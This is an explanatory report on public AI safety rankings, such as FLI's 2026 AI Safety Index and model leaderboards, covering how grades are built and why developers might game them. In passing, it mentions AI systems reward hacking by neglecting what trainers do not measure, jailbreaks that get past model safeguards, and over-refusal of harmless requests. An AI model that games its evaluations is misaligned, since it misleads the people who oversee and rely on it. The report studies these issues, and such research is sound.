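# Public AI safety rankings and how developers respond to them

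## What public AI safety rankings are and who publishes them

Public AI safety rankings compare AI developers on how they manage the risks of their technology, or AI models on how they behave in tests. Non-profits, university groups and a few companies publish them. None has legal power over the developers it ranks, so a low ranking hurts a developer only if people such as customers, journalists, employees or legislators read it and care.

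A recent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from advanced technology. In July 2026, FLI graded nine developers on an American school scale. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. This was the fourth edition since November 2024, and FLI still lists it on its homepage as the current one.

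FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 items, mostly from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company. Nobody inspected the companies from the inside. FLI concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to take their official reports as true, which is a serious limitation when assessing whether companies do what they say.

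### Rating companies and rating models

The FLI index is a company scorecard, which is a public rating of a developer's safety practices based mainly on documents, surveys and expert judgement. The other common type is the model leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models by their scores on a fixed set of safety tests. The two measure different things but are easy to confuse because both list familiar company names.

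When FLI's experts assess whistleblowing, they consider how much of its policy a company makes public, how good the policy is, and whether employees seem able to raise safety concerns without fear. This doesn't involve testing the company's models. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives every model the same prompts and scores the replies for such things as fairness and resistance to harmful requests. The scores don't depend on whether the developer has a whistleblowing policy or a safety team.

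A company can get a better grade for its safety plans than for how its models behave, or the reverse. In FLI's July 2026 grades, Meta got a C- for its safety framework (the document in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them) and a D- for "current harms", the part of the index that includes test scores. Alibaba Cloud got a D- for frameworks, having published none, and a C- for current harms, where FLI noted its stronger-than-expected benchmark results. The comparison is rough because the current-harms grade also covers matters such as watermarking, privacy and military use. Still, a customer who wanted to know how Alibaba's model would handle a dangerous request would have needed the current-harms grade, while a legislator who wanted to know whether Alibaba had a plan for dangerous capabilities would have needed the framework grade.

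Neither type of ranking certifies that a model is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the FLI scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in production. This limit is less obvious for a leaderboard, which records how a model actually replies to test prompts, but only in a setting that the tester chose.

### Some terms

An *indicator* is one item that a scorecard assesses, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. Some indicators are close to yes-or-no facts (did the company sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI?), while others require a lot of judgement (does it have a credible strategy for controlling systems more capable than people?).

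A *composite score* is a single number that a publisher makes by averaging or weighting several indicators or tests. Anthropic's overall C+, for example, is 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. It is the average of the company's grades in six domains, which ranged from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems. The composite doesn't show that spread, so two companies with the same score could have quite different weaknesses.

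Leaderboards most often measure the *refusal rate*, the share of test prompts that a model declines to answer. If a tester sends 500 requests for help with crimes and the model declines 450, the rate is 90%. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so some testers also check for *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless requests that only look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a running process.

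Leaderboards also develop two weaknesses as they age. First, once prompts are public, developers can train on them, either deliberately or by using internet text that contains them. One defence is a *hidden test set*, a set of prompts that the evaluator does not publish. The second weakness is *saturation*, which occurs when most leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. On a 500-prompt test, the difference between 98% and 99% is five prompts, so a ranking based on such scores means very little.

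### The main rankings

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that there are more safety benchmarks than before, but that the infrastructure for responsible AI as a whole has not kept pace with deployment. The table below covers the rankings most relevant to this report. The first four rate companies and the rest rate models.

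| Ranking | Publisher | What it rates | Source of evidence | Latest edition (or first release, for running leaderboards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Public documents, press reports, test scores, company survey | July 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI, a French non-profit | Companies' published safety frameworks | Text of the frameworks | July 2026 |
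| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, an individual researcher | Companies' work against catastrophic risks | Public information | Last update September 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT | How much developers disclose about their main models | Developers' disclosures | 2025 (third edition) |
| HELM Safety | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Models' resistance to harmful requests, fairness, robustness | Test prompts | First release November 2024 |
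| AIR-Bench | Same Stanford center | Models' answers on risks named in regulations and company policies | Test prompts | 2024 version |
| TrustLLM | Academic research team | Models' safety, ethics and other aspects of trustworthiness | Test prompts | First release 2024 |
| CAIS dashboard | Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit | Models' resistance to misuse, refusals, honesty under pressure | Several benchmarks | Running; in FLI's 2026 evidence |
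| AILuminate | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Chat models' answers to hazardous prompts | Test prompts, some of them hidden | First release December 2024 |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI, a US non-profit | Safeguards of four leading models | Automated attacks, some held back | July 2026 (version 1.0) |

Only AI Lab Watch looks dormant. According to FLI, it was last updated on 15 September 2025, and AI Safety Claims, a companion site on which Stein-Perlman analysed companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities, was last updated on 1 September 2025. By FLI's July 2026 report, neither had changed for most of a year, while companies release new flagship models every few months. For HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, the age of the test matters more than the date of the newest entry, because a leaderboard can add a new model but still use prompts from 2024.

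Even the company scorecards differ a good deal in what they measure. SaferAI assesses only the companies' frameworks. In the study behind its method, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. A score of 0% on a principle means that the framework does not mention it at all, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

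The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower because it scores only disclosure, not the quality of a developer's models or safety work. A developer that does very little safety work could in principle score well by fully disclosing that. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, so it does not clearly show that the same firms became more secretive. IBM scored far above the rest with 95 points, while Anthropic, first in FLI's index, landed in the middle group. FLI does not grade IBM, since it selects companies mainly for having the most capable models. The two indexes can therefore have different leaders, and a developer can truthfully advertise leading one without mentioning the other.

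The rankings are also less independent of each other than they appear in the table. FLI takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence, though FLI's own panel does the scoring. FLI also builds on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, and four of its 37 indicators are model test results: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and the CAIS benchmarks. If a company scores well with both FLI and SaferAI, the two results are not fully separate confirmations, because the groups reviewed much of the same material using largely the same criteria.

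The publishers include both advocacy groups and commercial firms. FLI campaigns on AI policy as well as grading companies, and its indicators reflect its own positions. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered FLI's survey. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* described the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a leaderboard that the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched after FAR.AI's. It has 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing a dozen new safety benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose own models are on the tracker. None of this shows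 that a ranking is wrong, but it helps to know who chose what the ranking measures.

### What the publishers hope to achieve

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the most direct about its purpose. In its two-page summary of the 2026 index, FLI argues that competition may reward profit over safety. It aims to make companies' practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and to help the public and policymakers tell real safety measures from empty commitments. The survey serves this second aim regardless of the grades. In the press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called it a win for transparency that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time, since their answers gave the public new information.

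On its 2026 results page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists how each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". A policy team could finish some of the suggestions in a few weeks, such as setting up and publicising a whistleblower policy at Z.ai. Others would take more than modest effort because they would change how the company is run. FLI asks Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause development, and asks OpenAI to give up its leadership's power to override the company's internal safety advisers.

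SaferAI has similar aims. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, it says it wants to make advanced AI safer through better risk management and to make the companies more accountable. Stein-Perlman was less confident in AI Lab Watch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. A reader asked why it then had so many numbers. One reply was that they were much better than nothing, and better than any existing substitute. All scorecards face this difficulty, because a table of scores reaches many more people than a set of documents but looks more exact than the judgements behind it.

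Publishers of model leaderboards tend to talk about customers and competition. FAR.AI tests how much it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards), and it found very large differences between models. Before this leaderboard, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparison with their own previous model, so outsiders could not compare companies. FAR.AI suggests that governments could write a minimum standard into their purchasing rules. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes for a "race to the top", iAfrica reported. He has in mind organisations that download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has released) and run it themselves, without the developer's protections around it.

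People close to the industry offer some support for these hopes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. It says that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk often remains a key motive for adopting safety measures. It also urges people who build on open models to consult safety benchmarks and leaderboards before choosing a model. The claim about motive is informed opinion and concerns reputation in general. The paper did not measure whether a particular ranking had changed a particular company's behavior.

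A ranking can inform the public even if no developer reacts to it, as long as the order is right. It can also prompt companies to do a lot of work and still mislead the public, if that work goes into improving the indicators rather than reducing the risks behind them. So it matters whether a low rank puts real pressure on a developer, how developers respond, and whether those ranked highly have safer internal practices and safer systems in public use.

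## Theory: why a published rank might change what developers do

FLI hopes that its grades will put pressure on AI developers, but a bad grade does nothing to a company directly. The argument that it will change what the company does has four premises:

1. Someone who matters to the company sees the rank, such as a customer, an employee, an investor, a regulator or a journalist.
2. A low rank costs the company something.
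3. The company can raise its rank by its own efforts.
4. Working on the listed items is a cheaper way to do this than becoming safer in general.

A company has a reason to respond to its rank if an audience cares about the rank, the company has something to lose, and it has a way to improve. The response may not make its systems much safer, since a company will usually take the easiest route to a better rank. Most of the evidence on these claims comes from older rankings of law schools and polluting companies, so it bears only indirectly on AI developers.

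### Does anyone who matters see the rank?

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the best-known study of a ranking that its audience follows closely. *Reactivity* is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Espeland and Sauder studied the magazine U.S. News & World Report's yearly ranking of American law schools, relying mainly on long interviews with people who ran law schools or taught in them. For a later article on the same ranking, they drew on interviews with 137 administrators and faculty members, according to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*.

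Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms that produce reactivity. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two schools are equally good, but one ranks slightly higher because of noise in the data. Strong applicants choose the higher-ranked school, its average test scores rise, and the next ranking counts those scores, so after a few years the schools really are different. The second is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. A school that trains local lawyers cheaply and a school that trains future professors have different purposes, but a ranking makes one look like a worse version of the other. The ranking also draws attention to the qualities it includes and away from everything else.

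The schools responded by moving money towards things that counted in the ranking, changing what their staff spent time on, and gaming the figures. They broke their rank into its components, worked out which ones they could most easily control, and set target test scores for admissions. Deans disliked all this. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) summarises the research as showing that the schools at first condemned the ranking, but couldn't risk losing the support of prospective students and employers, who found it useful. The schools therefore did things that raised their rank even when the benefit to students was less clear. ABA Journal described the resulting spending as a kind of arms race.

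Interviews are good evidence of how a ranking affects decisions, because administrators can explain why they moved money. They are weaker evidence of the ranking's overall effect, since nobody could observe the same schools without it.

AI safety rankings probably have a much less attentive audience than law school rankings. A law school applicant makes one expensive choice and can't try out several schools. Someone who uses a chatbot can try three in an afternoon, and will notice which one writes better long before finding out which developer has a whistleblowing policy. Large business customers, job candidates and legislators have more reason to look at a safety ranking. The premise would be false for these groups too if purchasing rules never mentioned the rankings, candidates had never heard of them and legislators didn't use them.

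### What does a low rank cost?

An audience can read a ranking and not act on it. The clearest way to measure what a bad rating costs a company is to see how its shares move when the rating comes out. Guest and Nerino (2019) did this for Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote at company meetings and rates how well companies are governed. When ISS downgraded a company, its shares returned −1.14% over three days. Guest and Nerino contrast this with Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010), who found no significant effect on share prices. The evidence that bad governance ratings cost companies money is therefore mixed, even for ratings that professional investors buy.

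Guest and Nerino also found that the price changes closely tracked ISS's proprietary analysis, which they take as a sign that the ratings contained independent information about the companies. An AI company scorecard may contain less independent information. FLI works mostly from public documents, so investors who already follow a developer closely would learn little from its grade, though others might learn a lot.

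A low grade could harm a developer without affecting its share price. It might make it harder to recruit researchers who worry about safety, or give a legislator a reason to ask questions. These are examples of the reputational motive that François and colleagues reported. This premise would be weaker if a low-graded developer still hired, sold and raised money as easily as a similar developer with a better grade. That comparison is hard to make because developers differ in many other ways, and a new model can change a company's fortunes in the same month as a new grade.

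### Can a company move its rank?

The most relevant evidence comes from KLD Research & Analytics, an agency that rated American companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined how several hundred companies responded. It is usually hard to tell whether a rating changed a company or the company would have changed anyway, so Chatterji and Toffel used an expansion in KLD's coverage. KLD expanded for its own reasons, not because the companies it added had just decided to clean up.

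The study found that newly rated companies that got a poor rating from KLD tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies that KLD had not rated or had rated more favourably. But a company with an unusually bad year will often look better the next year whatever anyone publishes, so the comparison is most convincing where the unrated companies polluted about as much to begin with.

The companies reduced actual pollution as well as improving their paperwork, and many could do so quickly and cheaply. Sharkey and Bromley give two examples from government records. An electronics company cut its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals company had shift supervisors walk round every four hours looking for leaks. Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies that had cheap ways to improve or more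 to gain from improving.

Sharkey and Bromley then asked whether rating a company also affects its peers. They predicted that companies would cut emissions more when KLD rated a larger share of their peers, because rated competitors make the ratings harder to ignore, give investors cleaner alternatives and show other companies what good practice looks like. Even an unrated company might cut emissions because it expects to be rated soon. They found that having more rated peers was often associated with lower emissions, but the relationship varied with whether the company itself was rated, whether its rating was good or bad and, often, with competition and regulation in its industry. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the study, companies responded to being rated whatever rating they got, which fits less well with the idea that a low rating is what prompts companies to change.

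There is also evidence that good ratings can backfire. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) summarises research on some of KLD's first environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, from the early 1990s, and reports that a favourable rating led companies to perform worse afterwards. If low-rated companies improve while high-rated ones get worse, a ranking could narrow the gap between companies without raising the average much.

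Those at the bottom don't always respond either. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a 1996 study in which business schools with disappointing places in BusinessWeek's ranking blamed the magazine instead of themselves. *Board reform versus profits*, a study of corporate governance ratings that Timothy Rowley co-wrote, concludes that research on school rankings, in contrast to Chatterji and Toffel's result, implies that schools at the bottom may be the least likely to adopt practices that would help them. A developer with an F might similarly decide that the ranking is unfair, or that raising its grade to a D isn't worth the effort.

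The premise would be wrong if developers did what a publisher asked and their position stayed the same. A developer's rank can stay the same even when its grade improves. All nine companies in FLI's index could earn a B, but only one can be first, so a developer that improves as fast as its competitors keeps the same rank.

### The multitask model

The first three premises concern how much a company responds, while a classic economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) addresses what it does in response. The paper's leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the test. Some teachers may also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who was caught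 in 1989 giving her students the answers in order to raise her own performance rating.

The model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. The agent divides effort between two tasks, t₁ (basic skills) and t₂ (higher-order thinking). The principal benefits from both but can measure only the first, and only with some error:

x = t₁ + ε

Here x is the test result and ε is random noise. The principal pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance. The agent puts more effort into a task until the extra reward no longer makes up for the extra effort.

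Now suppose that the agent finds an hour of either task equally burdensome. The agent will divide time between the two only if both pay the same for one more hour. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so any bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the principal needs both tasks done, it should offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can measure lateness but not care. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed price, because the contractor will still do a reasonable amount of work and has no reason to rush it.

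This result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. In the more general version, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets more costly as the agent does more of it, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The important term is C₁₂, which measures how work on one task changes the cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete and the bonus should be smaller, and it can even be best to penalise measured performance. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the bonus should be larger.

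For a safety ranking, the developer is the agent, the listed items are the measured task and general safety is the unmeasured one. Writing a safety framework to please a grader might take safety researchers away from their experiments, which would make C₁₂ positive. But it might also force the company to decide which dangers to test for, which would make the testing easier and C₁₂ negative. Under the model, whether ranking developers is a good idea therefore depends on how the listed work and the unlisted work affect each other, which can differ from item to item.

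The model fits AI rankings imperfectly. An employer sets the bonus, but FLI doesn't pay developers. It chooses the items and their weights, while customers, journalists and others decide how much a good grade is worth. General safety also brings some reward, since a serious accident can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. And Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal who can't measure a task can instead restrict the activities that compete with it. A regulator could do this by requiring certain safety work before release, but the publisher of a ranking could not.

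Several recent papers apply related ideas to AI. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that divide costly investment among capabilities while competing under a common evaluation, but its leaderboards rank AI models by user preference, not safety. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) concerns machine-learning contests, where contestants can do creative work that the organiser wants or mechanical work that inflates their measured score. They do too much of the mechanical work, which AI has made easier. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats the AI system itself as the agent that neglects what its trainers don't measure.

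The contest paper adds competition, which is absent from Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a single teacher. When agents compete for places, each one's shortcuts put pressure on the others to take shortcuts too, because a contestant who does only the useful work may lose to one who takes them.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem can be. A developer has 10 units of effort to spend on safety. Each unit spent on items the ranking lists adds 3 points to the developer's score and removes 1 unit of harm. Each unit spent on general safety work adds 1 point and removes 3 units of harm.

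If the developer wants the best possible rank, it spends everything on the listed items, which gains 30 points and removes 10 units of harm. Spending everything on general safety would gain only 10 points but remove 30 units of harm. The choice that earns the better rank therefore leaves 20 more units of harm in the world.

Suppose instead that 80% of the score comes from items that the developer can't see in advance, because the evaluator either hides them or replaces them for each edition. The listed items now make up only a fifth of the score, so a unit of work aimed at them adds 0.6 points. A unit of general safety work still adds 1 point, because it helps with listed and unlisted items alike.

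| How the developer spends 10 units | Points if all items are public | Points if 80% of the score is hidden | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on listed items | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Half and half | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| All on general safety | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The developer still cares only about its rank, but the best way to raise it is now also the best way to reduce harm. With these numbers, the developer's choice reverses once more than two-thirds of the score is hidden. This assumes that work on listed items produces a purely *item-specific gain*, a rise in score that does not extend to similar items left off the list. If a unit of that work also earned a third of a point on hidden items, the evaluator would have to hide more than three-quarters of the score. Only experiments can show whether real gains on safety tests carry over to refreshed tests.

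Hiding items suits leaderboards better than scorecards. An evaluator can easily keep 1,000 test prompts secret, but if it wants companies to publish a whistleblowing policy, it has to tell them so. FLI's list of suggested improvements would be pointless if the indicators were secret.

The example also shows that the effect of a crude ranking depends on what the developer would have done without it. If a careful developer would have spent all 10 units on general safety anyway, the ranking does damage. But if a careless developer would have spent only 2 units on general safety, removing 6 units of harm, a ranking that persuades it to spend 10 on listed items reduces harm by 4 more units.

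People often call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government tries to use them for control. The popular form of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the example, a developer that ignores the ranking and does 10 units of general safety work scores 10 points, while one that aims for the ranking scores 30 and removes a third as much harm. Anyone who chose between them by score would choose the more dangerous one. But the popular form is too strong, because the score in the 80% version of the example is just as much of a target and still puts the two developers in the right order.

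There is evidence that companies can meet some listed items without improving what those items are meant to measure. *Do ESG Governance Ratings Reward Form over Substance?* found that when publicly traded Korean companies set up a compensation committee, a group of directors that oversees executives' pay, their overall ESG ratings rose significantly, mainly because their governance ratings did. But there was no corresponding change in how closely pay followed performance, which is a large part of what such a committee is for. An AI developer could likewise publish a policy that changes nothing inside the company. The premise that some items can be met this way would be false if developers that improved on listed items usually improved just as much on similar items that no ranking counted.

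### From hundreds of companies to about ten

Some of what researchers learned from law schools and polluters should apply to AI developers. Developers can also read the criteria, see which items are easiest to change and assign a team to those. Commensuration applies too, since a single grade makes a developer of open models look comparable to one that keeps its models on its own servers, even though the two face different risks. FLI's table lists only nine developers, so a journalist can report every grade in one article, including those in the middle, which would be impractical with nearly 200 law schools.

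The self-fulfilling prophecy probably carries over less well to AI developers. It depends on people responding to a ranking in ways that change later scores, as law school applicants do when a ranking counts their test results. A developer with a high safety grade might attract more safety researchers and then do better work, but customers who avoid a low-graded developer don't make its models less safe. Law schools also faced one dominant ranking, while AI developers face several.

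Investors used KLD's ratings to choose shares. The US government's inventory of toxic releases provided a separate record of what the companies did, so researchers could check the ratings against it. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that companies with more KLD "concerns" went on to have slightly more pollution and more violations, while KLD's "strengths" did not accurately predict either. No similar inventory exists for the harm that AI systems cause, so if developers respond to a safety ranking, it is much harder to tell whether they have reduced harm or only made organizational changes such as setting up a committee.

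The small number of developers also makes the effect of a ranking hard to detect. Chatterji and Toffel could compare hundreds of companies, many of them unrated. Nearly all the leading AI developers already have a grade, so there is no good comparison group, and there are so few of them that one unusual company can change the average. Researchers studying ten developers could miss a real effect, or credit the ranking with a change that came from one chief executive's personality.

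### Does competition on capability matter more?

The main objection to the pressure argument is that a safety grade matters much less to AI developers than competing to release the most capable models. Developers that fall behind can lose customers and investment.

Research on other industries gives this objection some support. *Board reform versus profits* theorizes that companies can't pursue every goal at once and give public ratings a lower priority than their established profit goals. The paper is about corporate board governance, and AI developers may differ because some say safety is part of their purpose, and their staff may hold them to it. But the objection is plausible for any safety measure that would slow a developer down.

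A weak incentive can still lead a developer to adopt cheap measures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a better grade is worth $1 million a year to a developer in easier recruitment and better press. Writing and publishing a whistleblowing policy costs $100,000 in staff time, while delaying a new model for another month of testing costs $50 million in lost sales. The developer will publish the policy, but it won't delay the model, even if the grade is worth ten times as much. The objection is therefore correct about expensive measures, but it doesn't show that rankings have no effect.

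Items that take companies little effort to satisfy can also be useful. Once a company has published a whistleblowing policy, an employee can point to it in a dispute, and a journalist can ask whether the company followed it. This matches the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. The Korean committees show that this doesn't always happen.

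The two sides of this dispute predict different behavior from developers. If reputation is a weak but real incentive, developers with low grades should publish more policies and answer more surveys while releasing models as fast as before. If a low grade also led them to delay a release or give outsiders the power to stop one, reputation would matter more than the objection implies. If they left even the easiest items undone year after year, the most likely explanation would be that nobody who matters to them reads the rankings.

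## How company safety scorecards are graded

How a publisher turns evidence into a grade determines what a developer has to do to raise its rank. FLI's index is the best place to start because it covers a wide range of practices and FLI publishes the evidence its reviewers read. SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index assess different things, and they don't always rank the same companies in the same order.

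### How FLI arrives at a grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first chose which companies to grade. It used the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, to find the developers of the most capable models. It also considered whether a company was still investing in new frontier systems, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. Mistral was the only newcomer among the nine companies chosen.

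FLI then chose 37 indicators in six domains. It carried over 35 from the previous edition and added two, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use. Information sharing has ten indicators and current harms has nine, while safety frameworks, existential safety and governance have four each.

FLI collected evidence until 3 June 2026. On 20 April it emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters they rarely make public, and five of the nine replied. Sixteen questions cover whistleblowing, and others cover whether the outside experts who test a company's models have financial or other ties to it.

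FLI's grading sheets list the facts about each company under each indicator. Under the indicator for tests of biological and chemical dangers, Anthropic's entry describes five kinds of test on Claude Opus 4.7. In one of them, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested how much the model could help someone make a known weapon. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not mentioned". The evidence stops at 3 June, so Anthropic's grade is based on Opus 4.7 and not on Fable 5, which the company released later that month.

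Seven experts received the sheets on the day evidence collection closed. Six are academics in machine learning or AI governance, and the seventh runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. According to FLI's two-page summary, they all volunteered. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise, using a short description of each letter grade. In governance, for example, a C means a company has basic accountability mechanisms but applies them unclearly or inconsistently, and an F means it has no credible ones.

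Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain. One reviewer could base a current-harms grade mainly on test scores, and another mainly on lawsuits. FLI averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. The four indicators on existential safety therefore together count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

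This method lets experts use judgement where a checklist would be crude, but it makes the result hard to check. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that one gave an A and another an F. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so a single opinion can matter. If four people graded a domain and one of them changed a B to a D, the domain score would fall by 0.5 and the overall score by about 0.08, which is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

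### The July 2026 grades

The table shows FLI's scores and letter grades, except for the last column, which is a plain average of the six domain grades. The average uses FLI's scale, where an A+ is 4.3, a B is 3.0, a D- is 0.7 and an F is 0.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of the letters |
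|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 |
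| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 |

Anthropic's letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but FLI reports 2.66. The figures differ because FLI averages the reviewers' exact numbers and rounds them to letters only for display.

The conversion appears to round down. All nine companies have a higher score than their letters imply, and Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). An F can therefore stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. This matters most near the bottom of the table. The letters alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, because it got a D- for governance and Z.ai got an F, but FLI's exact scores put Z.ai ahead.

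Rounding down also helps to explain an inconsistency in FLI's report, which gives OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Axios reported the C. OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3, so the C is consistent with the other grades. In FLI's December 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. The 0.03 difference, which could easily come from one reviewer changing their mind, was enough to lower its grade. The gaps between the top four companies are much larger, so their order is more reliable than that of the fifth and sixth.

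### What the grades reward

A high grade could mean that a company tells the public a lot, has good rules, does a lot of safety work, or has systems and managers that have behaved well. FLI's indicators cover all four. The table sorts the indicators by which of these each one measures, based on FLI's definitions.

| Type of indicator | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: does the company publish or report something? | 8 | Instructions given to its deployed models, incident reports, answers to FLI's survey |
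| Policy: has the company adopted a rule, plan or public position? | 11 | The four parts of a safety framework, legal structure, signing the EU code of practice |
| Practice: does the company do certain safety work? | 12 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, rewards for people who report flaws, watermarking |
| Outcome: what have its models or managers actually done? | 6 | Four sets of model test scores, safety incidents, treatment of whistleblowers |

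Some of these placements are debatable. The incident indicator, for example, covers both what went wrong and how the company responded. But only about a sixth of the indicators concern outcomes, and that share would still be small if two or three indicators were moved. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, outcomes would make up about 13% of the overall score, and the four sets of test scores about 7%. The real shares are unknown because reviewers chose their own weights.

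The grades depend on disclosure more than the table suggests. FLI says its risk-assessment domain covers the tests companies have carried out, not their promises, but its evidence comes largely from the model cards in which companies describe those tests. A company that tested its model thoroughly and published nothing would look the same as one that never tested it. FLI admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. FLI also leaves out how well companies protect their models from theft, an important practice they rarely discuss in public.

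Some of FLI's evidence comes from companies' assessments of themselves, which FLI and its reviewers can't independently verify. For example, its grading sheet records that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into operation, based on Anthropic's own answer to the survey. That answer may well be accurate, but a less honest company could have given the same one.

There is a reasonable case for grading companies on what they publish. Outsiders can't hold a company to a rule they have never seen, and a company that wants credit for its tests can publish them. These reasons justify giving a secretive company a low grade for accountability, but they don't show that its models are more dangerous.

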